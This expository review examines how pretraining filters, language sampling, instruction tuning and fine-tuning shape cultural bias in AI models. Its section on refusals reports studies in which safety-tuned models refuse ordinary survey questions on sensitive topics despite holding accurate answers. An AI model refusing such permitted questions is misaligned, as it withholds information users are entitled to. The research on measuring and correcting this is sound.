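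The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, allow a finer comparison because the institute releases the checkpoint saved after instruction tuning. The table shows mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Country | Base | After instruction tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
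| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |

Most of the change comes with instruction tuning, and later stages mostly leave it in place, but the favored country differs between models. OLMo 2 7B shifted toward the United States, while OLMo 3 7B shifted away from it and toward Japan. The three Chinese-made Qwen models in the larger comparison mentioned China 134 times before tuning and 642 times after, a home-country effect of the kind that Czolgowski and Iyasele tested for in survey answers. Instruction tuning thus seems to narrow a model's examples, though not always to the same country, so the instruction data is the first thing to inspect. That data may contain little cultural material. The AI company Cohere (2026) tagged samples of popular datasets from each stage for cultural signals,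 and calls the decline in such content after pretraining the "culture funnel".

One weakness of the comparison is that the base models' prompt included worked examples, which the finished models' prompt normally did not. When the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the base models' prompt, the answers changed somewhat but still favored the United States and Japan.

Pretraining seems to matter more for differences between languages. The larger a language's share of Common Crawl, the more countries the models named when answering in it (rank correlation 0.84). They named 157 places on average in English and 38 in Amharic. However, this correlation does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction tuning, because instruction data is also scarce in languages with little web text.

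### American answers to local questions

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested localisation with 44 factual questions, such as what the emergency phone number is. They put these to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. For the 11 languages other than English, they then calculated

US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from coincidence.

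The second term is needed because some countries share the same answer. Indonesia and the United States, for instance, both have a drinking age of 21. On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against an expected 26%, a bias of 24 points.

To compare base and finished models, Mor-Lan and colleagues gave both the same three worked examples, with neutral content such as arithmetic. In every model family, the finished version had the higher US bias. But tuning tended to reduce a different imbalance, in which models favor some countries over others that share their language, such as Spain over Honduras.

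Both effects probably occur because tuned models list several answers to be more helpful. When a user asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. A longer list can include Honduras, but it very often includes the United States as well. The more a model's lists grew during tuning, the more its US bias increased, with a correlation of 0.95. Across all the models, 17.5% of responses gave the correct local answer and added an unnecessary American one, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one.

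The score counts a response as US bias whether it adds to the local answer or replaces it, although a Korean user can still find the right code in a list of three. Instruction examples that give only the local answer, or ask where the user is, would address the unnecessary additions. A model that replaces the local answer may never have learned it, and would then need new information.

### What a refusal hides

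Tuning also teaches models to decline some questions, and studies of opinion usually leave refusals out. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) examined what models would have answered if they had not refused. It compared 26 models with human answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, using 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their topics, which include homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

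Their accuracy score compares a model's answer with a country's average:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − country's average| / (highest option − lowest option).

If people in a country average 3 on a four-point question and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A refusal contains no number, so Zahraei and colleagues looked at the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Even when the reply begins with "I cannot", the model assigns some probability to "1", "2", "3" and "4". They rescaled those probabilities, calculated the average answer and scored it the same way.

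On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718 and the answers models gave freely scored 0.690, a difference of about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The full distribution of hidden answers was also closer to human answers, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.259, compared with 0.320 for free answers. The hidden answers had no such advantage on moderately sensitive questions.

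Checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B show when the refusals appear. Here the model was prompted to imagine being a person from the country in question.

| Checkpoint | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

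Refusals nearly quadrupled after instruction tuning, but the remaining answers did not get worse. They could have improved just because the model stopped answering the questions it got wrong. But for the smaller OLMo 3 7B, accuracy rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference tuning even on cases that every checkpoint answered.

These results are compatible with the finding that tuning moved Llama 2 towards American opinion, because Ryan and colleagues measured default answers and these are steered ones. Tuning can make a model's answers more American when the prompt names no country. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which can make it better at answering as an Egyptian when asked to.

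Excluding refusals from an evaluation can hide which groups models serve poorly. On sensitive questions, the 26 models matched Palestinian opinion most accurately (0.731) but also refused most often for Palestine (35.2%). Tuning does not inevitably cause high refusal rates, since GPT-5 was the most accurate model on sensitive questions and refused them slightly less often than harmless ones.

### Suppressed and wrongly learned views

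Zahraei and colleagues distinguish views that a model has learned but does not express from views that it has learned wrongly. They sorted the 29 sensitive questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the models were when they answered. Models often refused eleven of the questions but were accurate when they answered, which suggests suppression. Models rarely refused another nine but answered them inaccurately, which suggests wrong learning. Most of these nine were about gender equality. The remaining nine needed no correction.

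The refusal rates separate the groups fairly well. A statistical clustering method without a preset number of clusters put all eleven suppressed questions, and none of the wrongly learned ones, in high-refusal clusters. However, the researchers chose the cutoff between accurate and inaccurate answers themselves, and the topics separate less clearly. Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate, 42%, which the researchers interpret as suppression. But when models did answer these questions, their average accuracy was 0.58, the same as for gender equality. A model may sometimes refuse a question and sometimes answer it wrongly.

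A wider set of sensitive questions gives stronger reason for caution about the 0.718 and 0.690. Three language models rated the sensitivity of all 864 questions, and the top quarter contained 222 questions, including the original 29. On this wider set, the gap in average accuracy disappeared and the gap in Jensen-Shannon divergence shrank from 0.061 to 0.028. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that suppression is concentrated in the few topics that safety training targets, so the result does not extend to sensitive questions in general.

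The hidden answers are also unstable. Reversing the answer labels for one model, Tülu 3 8B, changed a question's score by 0.147 on average, five times the main gap. The changes went in both directions, but the average shift was still 0.070. The effect is also not universal, since 11 of the 17 instruction-tuned models with enough data had hidden distributions closer to human opinion than their free answers, by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The method can suggest suppression across a group of topics, but it cannot show that a model suppresses the correct view on a particular question.

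Mislabelled refusals, at least, do not explain the result. Human readers found that 27% of a sample of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Removing such cases widened the gap between hidden and free answers to the same questions from 0.025 to 0.030.

For suppressed views, the researchers recommend changing the preference data on the affected topics. A developer could look for pairs in which raters chose a refusal over an accurate description of public opinion, and relabel or replace them. Asking the model how an average person in the country would respond, instead of telling it to be that person, reduced refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. Asking in the local language lowered accuracy overall. The answers still withheld after the rewording were less accurate than those given, as one would expect if the rewording had released the accurate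 ones.

Rewording cannot correct a view the model has learned wrongly, because the model has no better answer to give. Zahraei and colleagues expect that only training data from the region will help with the questions on gender equality, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

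## Changing the pretraining data

Zahraei and colleagues propose adding text from the region to correct views a model has learned wrongly, which requires changing the pretraining data. The developer must decide which sources to add, which filters to drop or retrain, and how often to train on text in each language. Most experiments on these decisions test a model's knowledge, such as whether it recognises a stove in a low-income kitchen. That knowledge can improve without changing the model's default answers.

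### Finding more text

People speak about 7,000 languages, and Peppin and colleagues estimate that around 1,500 of them have easily available data. Much of that data is now in large, open multilingual collections such as HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb 2, which covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* on FineWeb 2 and its English counterpart, using the design of Apertus, an open multilingual model.

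A corpus can cover a language and still contain very little of it. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web without filtering by language. English made up 35.4% of the pairs, Telugu 0.036% and Maori 0.001%. Crawling more pages in the same way would add Telugu, but about a thousand times as much English.

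Text that is not already online is harder to collect. In the Aya project, volunteers around the world wrote instruction examples in their own languages. Peppin and colleagues report that 35 people started work on Burmese but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Building a regional model from scratch also takes computing power, and researchers in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia struggle to afford even to evaluate existing models.

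### How a quality filter carries a preference

A quality classifier scores each web page, and the developer discards pages with low scores or keeps fewer of them. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish texts it considered good from a random sample of Common Crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description. Their good examples, or reference texts, were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages popular on Reddit. The random sample had 240 million words. The classifier counts the words and short phrases on a page and calculates

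P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

where x₁ is how often the first phrase appears, w₁ is that phrase's weight, and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of phrases that are more common in the reference texts than in the random sample, and lowers the others.

A page scores highly if its word use resembles that of the reference texts, and nobody rates it for accuracy or clarity. The most common websites in the Reddit collection are British and American news outlets, so a well-written page on a subject they rarely cover can score badly.

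Gururangan and colleagues ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. A school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points below one in an entirely urban county, even after the researchers controlled for home values, education and school size.

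These social differences are modest, and all the school characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. The clearer problem is that the scores did not measure reliability. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, with no statistically significant difference.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million mostly English-language websites. The researchers used each site's "about" page to identify its creator's interests, occupation and country, then ran the filters on another page from the same site. The quality classifiers acted partly as topic filters. One trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages about research, film and music, while one trained on Reddit links gave them to pages about news, books and software. When the researchers discarded the tenth of all pages that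 the GPT-3 classifier scored lowest, they removed 33% of pages by home inspectors.

Filters that identify a page's language had a clearer geographical effect. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. This was partly because many of the East Asian sites sold equipment, and product pages scored badly. But when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest language scores of any continent. The filters sometimes mistook names of people, products and places for another language, and they gave low scores to pages that mixed English with another language, such as Chinese. A strict English filter can therefore remove English text by Asian writers.

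Image data can be filtered with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the text fits the image. The filter keeps image-text pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for dataset design, with a threshold that kept 30% of them. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English text, and 48% of those passed. These figures imply that English rose to about 57% of the filtered data and that only about 20% of pairs in other languages passed.

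CLIP had learned from English captions, so it was poorly suited to judging captions in other languages. Hong and colleagues also found that languages with less data before filtering tended to have lower pass rates, a pattern they call exclusion amplification. Sites with non-Western country domains passed less often than those with Western ones. This gap was smaller and sometimes disappeared when the researchers looked only at English text.

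An audit of this kind shows what a filter removes, but not how removing that data affects a trained model. Wang and colleagues measured this by training models on three sets of 5 billion pairs: an unfiltered English sample, a set selected by CLIP, and a set selected by their own classifier. CLIP filtering lowered the average error on standard Western-oriented tests from 23.2% to 22.1%, so a developer who ran only those tests would have adopted it. But on tests of cultural diversity, it raised the error from 49.5% to 55.0%, and filtering with their own classifier raised it to 61.8%.

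### Retraining a filter for other languages

Developers are unlikely to stop filtering text altogether, because much of the web is boilerplate, code and repeated material. In Sabolčec and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 38.5% on nine benchmarks without a quality classifier and 41.4% with their best one. The practical problem is building a filter for languages with few labelled examples.

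Their method starts from an English classifier that rates educational value from 0 to 5. They had a language model translate about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, and the classifier scored the translations. They then trained a small network to predict each score from the document in its original language. The network's input comes from a multilingual model that represents similar meanings similarly across languages, so the network can also score documents in languages missing from its training data.

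The researchers kept the top 10% of documents within each language, so the filter could not shift the balance between languages as CLIP filtering does, but it could still change which Turkish or Hindi pages remained. They checked for this by testing an 8-billion-parameter model on CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge. The model scored 61.6% with the new filter and 61.4% with a filter based on examples in the original languages. When the network had learned only from English documents, the score was 59.3%.

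Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting an English classifier adds no cultural bias as long as the classifier and the multilingual model have none to begin with. This condition is hard to meet because the new network learns to reproduce the English classifier's preferences. The CulturalBench comparison also lacked a model trained on the same amount of text without a quality classifier. Scores for individual countries varied more than one would expect from the average. Compared with the original-language filter, the new one scored 3.4 points higher on China and 7.6 points lower on Japan.

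Training one filter on several languages may work better than building a separate filter for each. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), a classifier trained on several languages gave better results for Chinese and Spanish models than classifiers trained on one language.

### How often to show each language

After filtering, developers can show a model some languages more often than their natural share. A common rule makes a language's share of training proportional to its size raised to a power:

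p_l = n_l^α / (n_1^α + n_2^α + …),

where n_l is the amount of text in language *l*. With α = 1, every language keeps its natural share. With α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Some papers describe the same rule with a temperature, which is 1/α.

Suppose a corpus contains 900 units of English, 90 of Hindi and 10 of Swahili. Raising each amount to the power α = 0.3 gives 7.70, 3.86 and 2.00. Dividing these by their total, 13.55, gives shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%. The table shows how other powers would divide a training run of 1,000 units, the same length as the corpus.

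| Power | English | Hindi | Swahili | Times each English text appears | Times each Swahili text appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.4 | 33.3 |

With a power of 0.3, training uses each Swahili text about 23 times as often as each English one. This ratio is (900/10)^(1 − 0.3), so it depends only on the power and the relative amounts of text in the two languages, not on how long training lasts.

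Developers usually measure these amounts in tokens, which can overstate how much content the training data contains in some languages. Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT uses more tokens for the same content in less well-resourced scripts. Hindi could therefore make up 28% of the tokens but less than 28% of the content.

In a training run of fixed length, adding Swahili text leaves less room for English. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes this tradeoff in a small multilingual model. Its developers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Reducing the power from 0.7 to 0.3 lowered perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 in the low-resource language but raised it in all four high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they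 decided against the change.

Performance in English falls mainly when English gets fewer tokens, and much less when languages are added. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares models that were each trained on 100 billion tokens. On an English test of choosing the correct ending to a short story, accuracy with natural shares was 75.1% for a model trained on 25 languages and 73.8% for one trained on 400. With temperature sampling, which gives English a smaller share, accuracy was 63.6% and 62.3%.

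### The cost of repetition

Giving a small language a larger share means showing the model the same texts repeatedly. The number of repetitions is

r = hD / n,

where *h* is the language's share of training, *D* is the length of the run and *n* is the amount of text available. In the example, Swahili has r = 0.147 × 1,000 / 10, or 14.7. Doubling the length of training would double it to about 29.

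Repeating text helps less each time and eventually does harm, because the model memorises particular passages and gets worse at predicting new ones. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which draws on more than 2,000 training runs, finds that a model can usefully see a scarce corpus 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with other data, much more often than when the model trains on that corpus alone. The best number of repetitions depends on the size of the corpus, the model and the computing budget. By this estimate, the example is close to the limit at 1,000 units of training and well past it at 2,000.

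A method called UniMax limits repetition directly. It caps the number of times each language's text is repeated, then divides the remaining training equally among the larger languages. With a cap of five in the example, Swahili would get 50 units and Hindi 450, leaving 500 for English. Swahili's share would then be 5% instead of 15%. The problem extends beyond very small languages. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual models improve with scale, includes Hindi and Hebrew among the languages whose available text can run out early in an experiment.

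Repeating text also doesn't widen the range of viewpoints, because it adds no new authors. If most of the Swahili text comes from a few news sites and religious organisations, showing it 15 times increases Swahili's share of training and gives those writers more influence, but it doesn't add the opinions of other Swahili speakers.

### Removing the English-only filter

The clearest before-and-after test of a data change comes from image models. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) trained models like CLIP on three versions of a large web dataset of image-text pairs. The first contained only pairs with English text, as was usual at the time. The second kept all languages, and the third used the same images as the second but translated all text into English. The study trained three models on each version to measure chance variation, and each model saw 10 billion pairs.

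They tested the models on image collections from many parts of the world. Dollar Street shows household objects in 63 countries, along with each household's income. GeoDE shows everyday objects from six world regions, and MaRVL shows concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages. ImageNet and COCO, the standard tests of image recognition and caption matching, contain mostly images from Western countries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

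| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, image to caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, caption to image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

Much of the improvement depended on translation. Removing the filter without translating the captions raised scores on Dollar Street and GeoDE by 0.3 points or less, which is within the margin of error. The tests used English names for objects, so models trained on translated captions had an advantage.

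A different test avoids this problem by using only the part of the model that processes images. Pouget and colleagues gave a simple classifier up to 25 example images per country and had it guess which country other GeoDE images came from. It was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model, 37.1% with the model trained on all languages and 36.5% with the translated version. Removing the filter therefore helped the model learn much more about how places differ, even without translation.

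On Dollar Street, the translated version did better than the English-only model for Africa and South America, but worse for North America and Europe. The gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest households fell from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy shifted towards groups on which the model had performed badly, although the poorest households remained far behind.

Changing the order of training can avoid part of the loss. When the researchers trained a model on the translated data and switched to English-only data for the last sixth of training, it scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model. Its landmark score was 45.9%, 2 points better than with English-only training but well short of the 49.5% reached without the switch.

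Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison between standard and culturally diverse tests at a larger scale. With the same computing budget, they trained one model on 100 billion different image-text pairs and another on 10 billion pairs shown ten times. Given ten example images per location, the first model correctly located 41.7% of Dollar Street images and the second 35.9%. The extra data made no significant difference across the standard Western-oriented tests.

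They also raised seven rare languages, including Swahili and Telugu, to 1% of training each. With the largest dataset, the error in matching images to Swahili captions fell from 79.5% to 65.8%, while the ImageNet error rose only from 28.5% to 28.8%. But the average error on Dollar Street, which tests recognition of household objects around the world, rose slightly, from 53.7% to 54.3%. Cusco Quechua did not get this increase because the researchers' language detector did not support it, and its error stayed above 93%.

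### Whether more languages bring more viewpoints

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) examined whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. It compared three of Google's Gemma models with three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

The researchers prompted each model to write a group of people's replies to an imaginary survey on a topic. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to one. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers calculated the share in favor on each topic and correlated these shares with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They then used a regression to relate the correlations to the models' scores on language benchmarks.

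Gemma models with better language ability matched survey opinion more closely in all four languages. The OpenAI models showed this pattern only in English. Their language ability had no significant relationship with the match in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched survey opinion less well. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. Three models in each family are too few to establish where such a threshold lies.

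A model's consistency predicted how well it matched survey opinion better than its language ability did. This is partly arithmetic, because inconsistent answers cannot correlate strongly with anything. If a model's results from two rounds of the same questions correlate at 0.25, their expected correlation with survey data cannot exceed √0.25, or 0.5. Repeated samples of human respondents correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent. The best correlation between a model and survey opinion was only about 0.4.

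The results also show why a language is a poor substitute for a country. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three did the equivalent in Danish and none did in Portuguese, although far more Portuguese speakers live outside Portugal than in it. Models built outside the West can lean similarly, as the Chinese-made Qwen models did on the cultural map.

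This is evidence against assuming that multilingual data will balance a model's opinions, but it does not show that such data has no effect. Rystrøm and colleagues compared finished models, which differed in size and later training as well as in pretraining data. The four languages they studied all originated in Europe, and opinion in most of the countries they studied is strongly correlated, so the results may not apply to Arabic or Hindi. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the added text and one without, and give both the same opinion survey before and after preference tuning.

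## Fine-tuning on survey answers and cultural examples

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a small set of examples, so it costs far less than changing the pretraining data. It can also target opinions directly, because surveys record how people in each country answer. The cheapest versions cost a few dollars and take minutes. However, correcting a model for one group can make it worse for others, and training on many groups at once can make it give nearly the same answer for all of them.

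### Turning a survey into training data

A survey contains at most a few hundred suitable questions, and the answers are very short, so developers often use a language model to generate more text from survey items.

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) started with 50 World Values Survey questions and the average answer to each in nine cultures, defined by language. For the claim that men make better political leaders than women, for example, the Arabic answer was "strongly agree" and the English one "disagree". GPT-4 rewrote each question in several ways, and a filter discarded rewrites whose meaning was too far from the original, as measured by another language model. GPT-4 then replaced some words with synonyms. Five rewrites of each question and two versions of each rewrite gave 500 new examples, which kept the original survey answers.

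The filter can miss changes in meaning. One published example rewrites the goal of making one's parents proud as a hope "to bring vanity to my parents", which people would presumably answer differently. Still, 50 human raters rated a sample of the rewrites 4.60 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals.

The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each culture, at about $6 each. These models beat the original by 8.1% on average, while a single model for all nine cultures gained a little over 4%. Using 500 generated examples worked best, and using 1,000 lowered performance on every task. Almost all the tests measured how well the models detected content such as hate speech or spam, so they don't show whether the models' opinions moved closer to those in the survey.

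Paraphrases add no new content, so for *CulturePark* (2024), Li, Teney and colleagues generated conversations instead. GPT-3.5 played both an English speaker called Lily and someone from another culture, such as Abdul, an Arab. The prompt included the survey answer for Abdul's culture and told the model to stay consistent with it. Without that instruction, Abdul's lines contradicted Arab opinion.

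The researchers cleaned the conversations in three steps. GPT-4 extracted the opinions about the target culture, and a check removed those that were irrelevant or contradicted the survey answer. They then grouped statements with similar meanings and kept one from each group. They obtained 41,000 training examples from 4,100 seeds. On Arabic content detection, the original GPT-3.5 scored 0.370 out of 1. The score rose to 0.451 after training on the extracted opinions, to 0.486 with contradictions removed, and to 0.514 with near-duplicates also removed. The whole process raised the Portuguese score only from 0.593 to 0.603.

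Removing contradictions also removes minority opinions. The survey supplies one attitude per culture, so the check treats an Arab's opinion as an error if it differs from that attitude. One extracted statement describes "the Arabian" as equating his or her parents' happiness with personal success, as if this were true of all Arabs. A model trained on such sentences can learn a stereotype even when the survey was accurate.

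### Training on mistakes and on context

Newer methods select examples based on the model's errors. In *CulFiT* (2025), Feng, Gao and colleagues started with statements about cultures from sources such as Wikipedia and social media. A language model turned these into questions and reference answers, and the model they wanted to improve answered the same questions. The researchers split both answers into individual claims and marked each reference claim as matched, missing or contradicted in the model's answer. A language model then wrote a critique based on the differences.

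The researchers translated these examples into other languages and back into English to check that the meaning had not changed. During fine-tuning, the model received the question, its own answer and the critique, and learned to produce the reference answer. The researchers then used preference tuning on questions where the model's answers had overlapped least with the reference answers. Leaving out the critiques lowered the final score on their own test from 72.9 to 68.6.

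On a test of everyday knowledge in local languages, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores for 15 of 16 countries. The score rose from 8.3 to 12.3 for Ethiopia and from 82.5 to 85.5 for the United States, so the gap between the two countries shrank only from 74.2 to 73.1. The model's answers to a 24-question values survey also moved closer to national answers, with the average distance falling from 174.8 to 135.2.

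*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a cultural preference is appropriate in some contexts and not in others. In a sentence about a typical Korean dessert drink, a model should favor sikhye, a sweet rice drink, over espresso. In a sentence about someone drinking at home alone, with no hint of a country, it should favor neither. Training that makes Korean and Western items equally likely everywhere would remove the preference in the first case too.

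The researchers trained the model on the same pair of items in both kinds of sentence. They scored each item by how much the sentence raised its probability, so that common words had no advantage. If Δ is the local item's score minus the Western item's, the two losses are

with a cultural cue: −log(1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))),

without a cue: (Δ/κ)²,

where τ and κ are constants. The loss with a cue falls as the local item gains on the Western one, while the loss without a cue is lowest when they are equal. Making sikhye more likely in every sentence would reduce one loss and increase the other, so the model has to use the context. A further penalty limits how far its preferences drift in neutral sentences.

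Across four models and ten language settings, the share of comparisons in which the model favored the Western item despite a local cue fell from 43% to 24%. In neutral sentences, the share averaged 50.2%, close to the 50% target, but it was 36.0% for Llama 3.1 8B in Vietnamese and 58.6% for Mistral 7B in Korean. When the researchers removed the loss for neutral sentences, Llama's average share there fell to 37.0%, so its preference for local items had spread to sentences without a local cue.

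These tests cover foods, names and similar items, each paired with a Western alternative. They don't measure opinions, but the same design could be applied to survey answers by training a model on both prompts that name a country and prompts that don't.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

CulFiT and CoCoA both use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves these unchanged and learns a small correction to add to some of them:

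W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A.

Here W is an original matrix, A and B are much smaller ones, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then B is 4,096 by *r* and A is *r* by 4,096. With *r* = 16, a common choice, training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

This lets a developer fine-tune a model with billions of parameters on one graphics processor. The developer can store the correction, called an adapter, as a small separate file and switch it on when needed. However, an adapter can change each matrix in at most *r* independent directions. While switched on, it also applies to every prompt, whichever country the prompt names. CoCoA shows that an adapter can learn to have different effects in two contexts, but its training examples included both.

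### When a correction moves the problem

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested the effect of training a model only on examples from the groups it serves worst. They compared Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with survey respondents in the United States, China and Slovakia. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was missing from the survey wave they used.

The researchers divided respondents by country, sex, age (four groups) and education (three levels). Of the 72 combinations, 63 had at least ten respondents, and these became the personas. Each model answered the question about the importance of God 100 times for each persona. The table shows the average normalised Wasserstein distance from the human answers.

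| Respondents | Bielik-11B (Poland) | Gemma3-12B (United States) | Qwen3-4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |

No model was closest to its home country or, in Bielik's case, to the substitute country. The result for Gemma is doubtful, however. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that it answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47, from Chinese respondents. That is more than twice the distance in the table. At that distance, Gemma would have been closest to Americans.

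The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen, each on the five personas it had served worst. Bielik's five were all American. For each persona, the training data contained the most common answer to each of 236 survey questions on subjects other than religion, for a total of 1,180 examples per model. Training took under 14 minutes.

Bielik improved on the question about God for all five personas, by an average of 16.8%. For example, before fine-tuning, it answered 5 about 90% of the time for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, although 37% of these men chose 10. Fine-tuning moved its answers up the scale, which reduced the distance between its answers and the men's from 0.365 to 0.289.

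The answers for other personas moved up too. This helped Slovaks, whose average of 6.4 is close to the American 6.7, and 20 of the 23 Slovak personas improved. But 20 of the 23 Chinese personas got worse, and the distance rose by an average of 50.2% across all 23. The five worst-served personas, previously all American, were now all Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over and the fifth aged 50 to 64. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled to 0.439, higher than for any of the Americans the correction was meant to help.

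This redistributes bias, and the usual summary statistics can fail to show it. Across the 58 personas not targeted in training, the average distance rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant, because Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese loss. Country averages are even more misleading. The published changes imply that Bielik's distance went from 0.173 to about 0.250 for China, from 0.249 to 0.217 for Slovakia, and from 0.288 to 0.277 for the United States. The three countries ended up closer together, which looks like greater fairness, even though the worst-served people were worse off than before.

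Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned how these Americans think from their answers on other topics. Qwen's results make this less convincing. It was trained on 1,003 examples from five Chinese personas, yet its distance from the real answers grew for four of them, and by an average of 13.9% across all five. For Chinese men over 65 with a medium level of education, its answers moved even higher up the religious scale, away from the real ones. At least some answers from both models therefore moved upwards, although one was trained on American responses and the other on Chinese ones. Fine-tuning may have only changed how the models use a numerical scale. Repeating the training with the survey answers shuffled between personas would help test this. The researchers instead suggest that Qwen was too small, or that its earlier preference tuning made it harder to change.

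In either case, Bielik's training data contained only Americans, so nothing in it discouraged a change that applied to everyone. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose penalising any loss of accuracy for other groups during training, which would be a fairness constraint.

### Better scores with less variety

Training on many countries at once does not guarantee a balanced model. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China and the United States. They tested the models on 31 questions, using 80 other people per country. Each prompt described one person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and told the model to answer from that person's perspective.

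The alignment score measures how similar the model's answer is to that person's real answer. On questions with ordered options, an answer close to the real one gets partial credit. The diversity score measures how much the model's answers differ between people from different countries. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it lowered diversity from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model. One version of Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, while real people scored 37.9. People used an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the models used 2.06 to 2.66 before fine-tuning and 1.06 to 1.71 afterwards. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data did not prevent this loss of diversity.

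A model can raise its alignment score by giving everyone the most common answer. Suppose 50% of a group choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, with no order between the options. A model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 50% of the time. A model that reproduces the group's distribution perfectly, and so picks A in half its answers, matches only

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%

of the time. The score therefore favors the model that leaves out half the group's opinions.

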